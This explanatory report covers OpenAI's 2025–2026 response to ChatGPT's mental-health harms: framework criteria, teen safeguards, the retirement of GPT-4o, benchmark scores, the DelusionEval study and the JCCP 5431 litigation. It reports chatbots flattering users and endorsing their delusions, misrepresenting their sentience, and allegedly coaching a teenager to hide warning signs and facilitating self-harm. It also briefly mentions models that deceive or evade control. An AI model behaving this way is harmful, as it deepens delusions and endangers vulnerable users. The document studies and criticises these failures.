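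A year later, OpenAI returned to a related subject, "harmful manipulation", in a section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document, published on 28 May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Would mental health meet the five criteria?

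OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It has not published an assessment of whether mental-health risks meet these criteria.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if frontier AI enables an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. For one person, the pathway is fairly easy to describe: a delusional spiral leads the user to stop medication or cut off friends. Allan Brooks's transcript documents the early steps in detail. A pathway to thousands of casualties is harder to establish, since causation was disputed even in the individual lawsuits. Still, mental health seems to meet the standard, which is low. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because of what it might lead to, so a pathway doesn't need a history of casualties.

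To count as measurable, a risk needs tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". OpenAI's tests for psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance measure something relevant, namely whether a reply follows OpenAI's guides, but nobody has shown how well that predicts what happens to the user. GPT-5.1's mental-health results on the difficult tests and in live use pointed in opposite directions, though with low confidence. These conversations are also rare, as OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025, which makes any count uncertain. Mental health therefore counts as measurable only on a generous reading of "closely".

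Severity depends on a number that nobody has. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT caused serious additional harm to one in 1,000 of them:

1,200,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,200 people

That is close to OpenAI's threshold, although "thousands" arguably means at least 2,000, which would require a rate of one in 600. A rate of one in 10,000 would give a total of 120. The true rate could be far below that, or ChatGPT could prevent more harm than it causes.

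The answer also depends on the period, because the 1.2 million is a weekly figure and OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit. If six million different people showed these signs over a year, a rate of one in 3,000 would reach 2,000. OpenAI also does not say whether lives saved would offset lives lost, or whether a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital is a "grave injury". The definition's economic threshold is much harder to reach, since $10,000 of damage to each of 1.2 million people would total only $12 billion.

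The requirement that a harm be net new is a serious obstacle. OpenAI asks whether the outcome could already happen with tools available in about 2021, without frontier AI. Suicide and psychosis could, and people encouraged one another's delusions long before chatbots. Some of the technology already existed too. In 2020, OpenAI's staff had seen disturbing answers about suicide from the model behind Replika.

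But OpenAI's test includes whether the outcome could happen "at that scale" or "for that cost", and the case for mental health is stronger on those criteria. ChatGPT wrote more than a million words to Brooks in three weeks, adapting each reply to him. In 2021 hardly anyone could have bought that much tailored attention. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons, which existed before AI, because it worries that a model would let novices make them. The analogy is limited because mental-health harm at a new scale would mean additional illness or deaths, and showing that they are additional requires the same unknown rate as the calculation above.

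The last criterion requires that severe harms be felt as soon as they occur, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A death cannot be remedied. But the harm in these cases builds up over weeks or months, one person at a time, and some of it is reversible. Brooks gave up his theory after consulting another chatbot. OpenAI can also change a model that is causing problems, as it did within days in April 2025.

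A company can only correct harm that it has noticed, though. Altman received the first wave of strange emails in March 2025, and it was October before OpenAI published an estimate of how many users were in distress. Slow, scattered harm can be harder to notice than a cyberattack. Even so, this criterion seems meant for risks that leave no time to learn from mistakes, and mental-health harms mostly leave some time to do so.

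OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for leaving mental health out of its tracked categories, mainly because no one had shown harm on the required scale. That uncertainty is also a reason to make it a research category. OpenAI created these partly for areas that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", which describes mental health quite well. For such areas it promises to develop threat models, improve its tests, share summaries of its findings where feasible and send reviews to the Safety Advisory Group. It was already doing some of this for mental health. The added review and publication would have partly met Steven Adler's request in October for regular reports.

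### What commentators made of the post

An unsigned article in the Arabian Post presented Altman's post as a departure from messages that led with AI's benefits. This view seems to have been uncommon, and the closest comments in other coverage made different points. *OpenAI Seeks Expert to Manage Growing Risk of Self-Improving AI*, a post on SmarterX's company blog, called Altman's framing "unusually candid" but was about self-improving AI. Garner (2026), in *Why Chat GPT Now Needs a Head of Preparedness*, also found the role's framing notable, but was referring to the word "preparedness", an uncommon label at technology companies.

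There is better evidence that Altman was continuing an old habit. In an April 2026 column that did not discuss the post, Platformer argued that he and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. It noted that in 2025 he had compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. But those warnings were about future machines, which are a different kind of problem from a product that might be making its current users ill.

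The closer precedents are from August 2025, when The Decoder reported that Altman was warning publicly about emotional dependence on chatbots and Psychiatric Times reported that OpenAI had "finally acknowledged" harm to vulnerable users. In October, by contrast, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental-health issues. The word "preview" in December is less reassuring, although the two statements are compatible if he expected more capable models to bring new problems.

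The Independent's *ChatGPT maker hiring 'head of preparedness' to deal with dangerous AI* (2025) mentioned that some people accuse OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of its technology to promote it and attract investment. That is plausible for warnings about superhuman hackers, because an AI that can hack that well is also impressive. It makes little sense for warnings about mental health, because no customer or investor is likely to want ChatGPT more because it may worsen delusions, and admitting that risk could be awkward in court.

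Gizmodo's *'This Will Be a Stressful Job'* focused on Altman's phrase about how people could abuse models' capabilities. It connected this to OpenAI's answer to the Raine family a month earlier, which had cited Adam Raine's rule violations as a potential cause of his death. Gizmodo thought abuse by users was a large part of how OpenAI understood its products' effects on society. It expected the new head to show that the company had reduced the risks enough to avoid legal liability.

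The connection is fair, since OpenAI did make that argument in court. But the Preparedness Framework offers a more ordinary explanation for the wording. It describes two main ways a risk becomes real, which are that a malicious user misuses the model or that a misaligned model causes the harm itself. Someone hiring a person to run that framework would naturally write about abuse. Whatever Altman intended, most of the mental-health cases involve no malicious user. Misalignment fits them better, because a model that flatters someone into a delusion isn't doing what its developers want. OpenAI, however, was mainly concerned with models that deceive or evade control.

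Other commentators doubted that the job could fix much. O'Brien thought it "a little late in the game" to assign someone to mental health, and The Verge captioned its article's picture "ISO corporate scapegoat" (ISO means "in search of"). OpenAI had staff and outside clinicians working on the problem well before December, so O'Brien's complaint is partly mistaken, but it is fairer as a criticism of the years before 2025.

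Business Insider's *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill* quoted Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, who called the role "close to an impossible job" because the new head would sometimes have to tell Altman to slow down or give up a goal. Richard Lachman, who teaches digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, expected OpenAI to choose someone "on brand", who could protect its reputation for safety without holding back growth.

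The framework supports Grossman's concern, since the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership can overrule it. The Head of Preparedness can supply evidence against a launch but cannot veto it under the published rules. Gizmodo cited commercial pressure as another difficulty. Altman had recently implied that OpenAI's annual revenue would grow from about $13 billion to $100 billion in less than two years, partly through new devices and tools to automate science, which the new head would also have to assess.

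Quartz made the most useful comparison, setting the post beside both the listing and the framework. It called the work "industrial plumbing" and said it covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. It treated psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance as "product risk" for a chatbot that people talk to when they are distressed. Quartz also recalled the complaint of Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety leader, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On this account, the job's brief was a bigger problem for mental health than its difficulty, since even an excellent Head of Preparedness might spend little time on the subject.

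### Dylan Scandinaro's appointment

On 3 February 2026, 38 days after advertising the job, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro had taken it. Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. In the Bloomberg report *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*, Tang presented the move as another example of large technology companies competing for staff.

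VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* reproduced the start of Altman's announcement. "Things are about to move quite fast", he wrote, and OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" that needed "commensurate safeguards". He said Scandinaro would lead efforts to prepare for and reduce severe risks. Altman added that he would sleep better that night, and that they would work closely on changes needed across the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman considered Scandinaro "by far the best candidate".

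In his own post, Scandinaro wrote that AI had great potential benefits but also brought "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He added, "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!"

Neither man mentioned mental health in the statements VOI and The Decoder reported. Altman now described the job in terms of powerful models and severe risks. Scandinaro's phrase "irrecoverable harm" is close to the framework's criterion of irremediable harm. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had recently given a new coding model a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk, so the new head had urgent work in an area the listing had named.

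The team's later recruitment followed the same priorities. In May 2026 it was offering up to $445,000 for a researcher to study the risks of AI systems that improve themselves, according to the OECD incident-monitor entry *OpenAI Offers High-Paying Role to Address Future AI Self-Improvement Risks* (2026).

By August it was unclear whether Scandinaro's team still existed in its original form. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of a restructuring. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained.

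## Changes to ChatGPT in 2026 and whether they worked

By the time Scandinaro took the job in February 2026, OpenAI had started predicting ChatGPT users' ages and had announced that it would retire GPT-4o. Later in the year it shelved a plan for erotic conversations, let adults name someone to alert in a crisis, and launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's newer models respond better than GPT-4o to people in a delusional spiral, but almost none on how those people have fared.

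### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's 2025 protections for teenagers depended mostly on users giving their true age or linking their account to a parent's. On 20 January 2026 the company began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate draws on the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about as one of the signals.

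If a user's estimated age is under 18, or OpenAI is not confident either way, ChatGPT applies its teenage settings. These reduce exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, material promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. An adult wrongly given these settings can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only age information. The estimate can change, so an adult may lose full access after months of ordinary use.

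The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that it had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, 12 million minors would have adult settings. If the system also mistook 10% of 800 million adults for minors, 80 million adults would have teenage settings, nearly as many as the 88 million minors it had classified correctly. Treating more doubtful accounts as teenage would let OpenAI catch more teenagers, but it would also restrict more adults. The 12% figure dates from around March, and accuracy may have improved since.

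On 18 August OpenAI expanded the teenage settings into ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. Much of it concerns homework, but *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) also says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said staff had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it" (Ortutay, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, 2026). These rules address one of the Raine family's main complaints, that GPT-4o's human-like empathy made Adam dependent on it.

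OpenAI also added alerts to parents about eating disorders. When researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers in 2025, ChatGPT typically warned about risky activities but then gave detailed, personalised advice on them, including how to hide an eating disorder.

The parental alerts still require a linked account. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the teenage version should be safe even without parental controls. That is a better goal than relying on parents, but a 16-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult doesn't get the teenage version.

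### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. It did not mention delusions, emotional reliance or the lawsuits. OpenAI was unlikely to call GPT-4o unsafe while defending it in court, so the omission is weak evidence about why it removed the model.

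*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that the 0.1% came to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a product with more than 800 million weekly users, so the real number may have been several times higher. GPT-4o's share was also higher than 0.1% among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

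Some of them were distraught. One compared GPT-4o's professions of love with those of other models and wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." When Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement directly, but he said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". A few users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's API, which lets developers use the company's models in their own software and still offered GPT-4o.

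Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend because they were "losing their support system". She also thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available for six months after the August 2025 protests, which gave users time to move on but also to become more attached. In its notice, OpenAI referred users to the friendlier styles in newer models and offered no other help.

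### The shelved adult mode

In the same notice, OpenAI said it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults. The erotica that Altman had promised for December 2025 had by then slipped to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put it off indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, investors saw little profit for the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and some staff thought the project didn't fit the company's mission. Advisers warned that erotic conversations could create unhealthy attachments, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's well-being council had unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI said it would first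 do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment.

This decision avoided a new source of emotional reliance but did not fix any of the failures of 2025. It also suggests that Altman was too confident in October, when he said OpenAI could safely relax most restrictions. The council got the outcome it wanted, but the investors wanted it too, and it isn't clear how much the council's advice would have counted otherwise.

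### An alert for adults

The 2025 alerts went only to parents with linked accounts, but three of the four people whose deaths led to the November lawsuits were adults. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a similar safeguard, which it described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message includes no part of the conversation.

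A flag under Trusted Contact can reach another person, unlike the flags that OpenAI's system allegedly put on Adam Raine's messages. This works only if the user has set up the feature beforehand, which people planning to hide their distress are probably among the least likely to do, and users can remove their contact later. The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would not have alerted anyone to Allan Brooks's belief in his discovery or to Stein-Erik Soelberg's suspicions about his mother.

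Reviewers would have a lot of work if more users added a trusted contact. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a trusted contact, reviewers would have to check conversations from 12,000 people a week, or about 71 an hour, not counting false alarms.

### OpenAI's own test scores

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, where its safeguards had been less reliable. By May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) included these tests under the name "dynamic mental health benchmarks".

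In a fixed test, a model adds a reply to an existing conversation. A dynamic test is much closer to how Brooks's conversation went wrong, because a simulated user responds to what the model writes and a small early mistake can grow into a large one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that model's results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and noted that the tests check only whether a reply violates OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's other scores in this area also measure only that. In these tests, OpenAI uses "mental health" only for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A score of 0.90 means that 90% of the replies were acceptable under OpenAI's rules, whether or not they helped the user.

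OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) gives scores for the voice model that became the default for paying users. OpenAI took one set of test prompts from real voice conversations that its older models had handled badly and generated the other from its own policies.

| Test | Prompts | Previous voice model | GPT-Live-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | Real | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mental health | Generated | 0.57 | 0.84 |
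| Emotional reliance | Real | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Emotional reliance | Generated | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | Real | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Self-harm | Generated | 0.72 | 0.98 |

GPT-Live-1 improved greatly on the generated prompts, but on the real ones it improved only for self-harm. OpenAI cautioned that gains on generated prompts might not carry over to actual use, and that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous.

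The fall in emotional reliance from 0.88 to 0.82 was not statistically significant, but the test may have been too small to detect a real decline. If the two models' results were independent, a gap this size would usually be significant with about 270 replies from each model.

The voice system can also end the conversation in higher-risk cases. The Raine family wants a court to require something similar when users discuss self-harm.

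OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test. OpenAI found significant gains in conversations where an intention to self-harm is clear only from the whole exchange. It also tested the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This should help with users like Adam Raine, whose flagged messages accumulated over months. In tests with teenage protections switched on, Astra improved in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

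These results can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores because the tests and the grading have changed, and OpenAI itself warns against comparing results across system cards. GPT-Live-1's 0.82 for emotional reliance is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT has become much worse since October 2025, when OpenAI reported 97%. A sound comparison would test old and new models on the same test, but OpenAI's cards mostly compare a model with its recent predecessors.

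### DelusionEval

Researchers at Stanford and other universities made the longer comparison in August 2026. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 391,562 messages from the chats of people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, connected with their chatbot use. GPT-4o wrote almost 90% of the chatbot's messages. Brooks and others helped the team find participants.

From the transcripts of 18 people, the researchers chose 589 stretches of conversation, typically about 20 messages long, that clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours:

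- sycophancy: praising the user, attaching grand significance to their ideas, reflecting their ideas back in summaries, dismissing contrary evidence, or reporting that others admire them
- delusion: endorsing a delusion, misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience or its abilities, or dwelling on metaphysical themes
- relationship: expressing romantic interest or friendship, or claiming a unique connection
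- facilitating self-harm or violence
- discouraging self-harm or violence

Only the last two behaviours, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are desirable.

To test a model, the researchers give it the user's first message from a stretch of conversation and record its reply. They then replace that reply with the original chatbot's answer, add the user's second message and record the model's new reply. They repeat this for each remaining user message. GPT-5.1 grades each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a cutoff turns the grade into a yes or no. In earlier work this method agreed with human judges 77.9% of the time.

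Moore and colleagues tested 16 models from five developers. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed some of the behaviours, with the original conversations for reference.

| Behaviour | Original | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |
| Misrepresents its sentience | 81.1 | 45.4 | 13.9 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
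| Attaches grand significance | 81.8 | 45.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 90.8 | 50.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 |
| Discourages self-harm | 28.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did far better than GPT-4o and better than the other companies' models in the table. OpenAI seems to have made this problem worse before making it much better, because GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies, about half GPT-4o's rate.

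GPT-5.4 should be compared with the GPT-4o column, not with the original conversations, because the researchers deliberately picked stretches where the chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any fresh set of replies would look better. The original users also had ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which the test left out. The researchers also used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the versions Brooks and Torres used in May 2025.

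The weakness in long conversations remains. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of those replies may have answered messages that didn't call for discouragement, but that doesn't explain the increase.

Setting GPT-5.4 to reason at length lowered its rate of delusional behaviour by 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This result gives little support to OpenAI's 2025 decision to route sensitive messages to reasoning models, and suggests that a model's training matters more than how long it reasons. The researchers also read the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen model and found that it often justified harmful replies as role-play or creative writing.

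The sample of 18 people is small, but the main comparisons between OpenAI's models held up when the researchers removed any one participant. A bigger limitation is that the user's messages never change. If GPT-5.4 had challenged Brooks on the first day, he might have given up his theory, argued, or gone to another chatbot, and a replay can't show which. OpenAI partly funded the study, and one of its models did the grading. Favouritism by the grader seems unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also OpenAI models and did badly. The study did not include GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

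### Who is responsible for mental health now

Mental health was still not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework in July 2026. OpenAI may have revised other parts of the framework since April 2025, but the GPT-Live card listed the same three categories as before. Similarly, OpenAI's job listing *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes threats that "could scale to an extreme level of severity" and names biology, cyberattacks, attack planning and loss of control.

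The people who train ChatGPT's everyday behaviour and build its features are responsible for mental health. OpenAI puts its mental-health tests in the general safety part of its system cards, alongside those for sexual content and personal data. Fidji Simo was leading the company's mental-health initiative in November 2025, and by August 2026 Mishkin was responsible for child development. OpenAI did not name an executive in charge of adults' mental health in its announcements of Trusted Contact and the February update.

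The difference in status affects how OpenAI handles each risk. GPT-6 Astra reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to protect the model even during internal use, and OpenAI paused work that did not comply. When GPT-Live-1 scored worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance with real prompts, OpenAI called the decline slight and released the model. The Safety Advisory Group's published conclusion on that launch covers only the three tracked categories.

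## Courts and governments in 2026

By early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused anyone's death or delusions. Judges had ruled mostly on procedure, such as which court should hear which case. At least ten states had sued OpenAI, and California and New York had laws in force on chatbots and self-harm.

### How 12 lawsuits became JCCP 5431

On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing the seven suits described earlier, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked California's Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts, to assign those cases and the Raines' case to one judge. In their request, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court order, they argued that all eight cases involved the same version of the same product. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and did not want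 to repeat this for each case. They also wanted to avoid contradictory rulings on legal questions that no appeal court had settled.

OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. Jay Edelson's law firm represents both plaintiffs. The order doesn't give their reasons, but they may have wanted to avoid delay. The Raines had sued first and already had OpenAI's answer, and coordination would tie their case to others that had barely begun.

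Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it in a written order on 3 February. The proceeding is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431 (for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding). Coordination puts one judge in charge of evidence-gathering and legal motions for all the cases without merging them. Each plaintiff must still prove their own injury, and the cases can go to separate trials.

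Reports have given the number of original cases as 10, 12 or 13. The order shows how the total grew:

| Date | Cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 November 2025 | Raine and the seven November suits | 8 |
| 2 January 2026 | First County Bank | 9 |
| 26 January | DeCruise and Gray | 11 |
| 29 January | Jacquez | 12 |

The correct number of cases for February is 12. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published after the hearing but before the written order, gave 13. The extra case was probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which the lawyers had listed in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no evidence of proper notice, but said the next judge could consider it. Nothing in the order explains a count of 10, since the total went from nine to 11 in a day.

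Murphy paused all the cases until a trial judge was assigned. On 27 February OpenAI said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. By August the proceeding was before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Two plaintiffs had opposed coordination, and Schulman warned that he would change the team if its members did not cooperate.

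This seems to be the court's latest publicly reported step. Schulman had apparently not set a trial date or ruled on a demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if the facts it alleges were true.

### New plaintiffs

More people sued during the year. In June a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

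In October the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits with partner firms. In two of them, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges the conversations convinced him he could not live a good life.

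In Raine, OpenAI's argument about causation relies partly on Adam's suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. The Habib case could test that argument, because Habib's lawyers say he had no history of mental-health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If they are right, OpenAI would need a different argument, although the lack of a known cause doesn't establish that ChatGPT was responsible. Tech Justice Law expects all three suits to join JCCP 5431.

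Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over shootings, medical advice and the collection of children's data.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Every injury claim in these cases requires proof of causation. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defect or the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only or main cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

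California has two tests for a design defect. Under the first, jurors ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. This test suits obvious failures. Few parents would expect a homework helper to urge a suicidal teenager to hide a warning sign from his family, as the Raines allege the chatbot did. The test is harder to apply to delusions, because many people don't have a clear expectation of how a chatbot should respond to someone who thinks they have made a great discovery.

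Under the second test, if the plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors can consider how likely and serious the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

Feasibility is hard to assess for a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that no one programs a model's individual replies, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses its words. Plaintiffs can instead point to decisions that people made, such as training on users' thumbs-up ratings or letting a conversation continue after hundreds of self-harm flags.

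Plaintiffs could also use the DelusionEval results, in which GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions about half as often as its successor GPT-4o. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer model at the time, though the company could reply that GPT-4 Turbo was worse in other ways. OpenAI's later safeguards may also help show that a safer model was feasible. California bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence, but its courts have allowed such evidence in strict-liability claims.

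A strict-liability claim for failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew, or could have known from the science of the time. The plaintiff must also show that the danger was substantial, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the harm.

Before Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, OpenAI had written about emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card, and Altman had received the strange emails in March. By the time Allan Brooks asked about pi on 6 May, OpenAI had also withdrawn the sycophantic update and, on 2 May, publicly connected such behaviour with mental health. The later date gives Brooks a stronger argument that OpenAI knew of the risk.

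Brooks may also have a stronger argument that a warning would have helped. He kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check, so he might well have listened to a clear statement that long conversations can reinforce false beliefs. A warning might have done less for a teenager who was already suicidal, although his parents could have acted on it.

To prove negligence, plaintiffs must show that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. Their most relevant allegation is that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week. In the four November suits over deaths, the plaintiffs also allege negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence. They rely on California's law against aiding suicide, which applies only to deliberate acts. They would presumably have to show that OpenAI acted with intent, which is a serious obstacle because a model's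 reply is poor evidence of what anyone at the company intended.

To win a wrongful death claim, the family has to prove that a wrongful act, such as negligence or supplying a defective product, caused the death. The claim has no separate standard of fault, so it fails if the underlying claims fail.

### OpenAI's defences

Causation is probably OpenAI's best defence in the suicide cases. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though there are exceptions. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect both sides to challenge each other's experts before trial. If a judge excludes the plaintiffs' experts on causation, the case could end before it reaches a jury.

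Misuse is a weaker defence. In California, it generally defeats a product claim completely only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not have foreseen it. That is hard to argue here, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users. OpenAI could more realistically use this defence to reduce damages. For example, if a jury put a family's losses at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, OpenAI would owe at most $7 million.

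OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Its court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. The label matters because strict liability applies to products, while plaintiffs suing over a service normally have to prove negligence.

Courts have divided on whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Facebook's owner, Meta, finding Facebook more like a service. That year a federal judge in the same state instead considered whether individual features of social media platforms were products.

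The closest precedent for chatbots is Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the company's chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features. The plaintiffs in JCCP 5431 have likewise framed their complaints around design features, including memory and sycophancy. If OpenAI persuaded the court that its chatbot is not a product, it would probably defeat the strict-liability claims but not all of the negligence claims.

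Character.AI also raised a free-speech defence, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbot writes. According to National Law Review, the judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company could try again with more evidence, so Bloomberg Law's report that she rejected the defence slightly overstates the ruling. The decision came from a federal trial court in another state, so it doesn't bind Schulman.

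The last defence is Section 230, the platform-immunity law, which covers only content supplied by other people. A social network can say that a user wrote the harmful post, but OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI could argue that the replies derive from users' prompts and other people's writing, but Section 230 still looks like its weakest defence. Plaintiffs can also try to avoid it by basing their claims on ChatGPT's design.

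### Two rulings on 13 April

Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025, separately from the state suit over his mother's killing. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case, arguing that the state case covered the same events. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, under which a federal court can sometimes defer to a parallel state case.

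Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that the two cases raise different questions, namely whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions and harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death, and whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. A jury could answer yes to one and no to the other, so the state case might not resolve the federal one.

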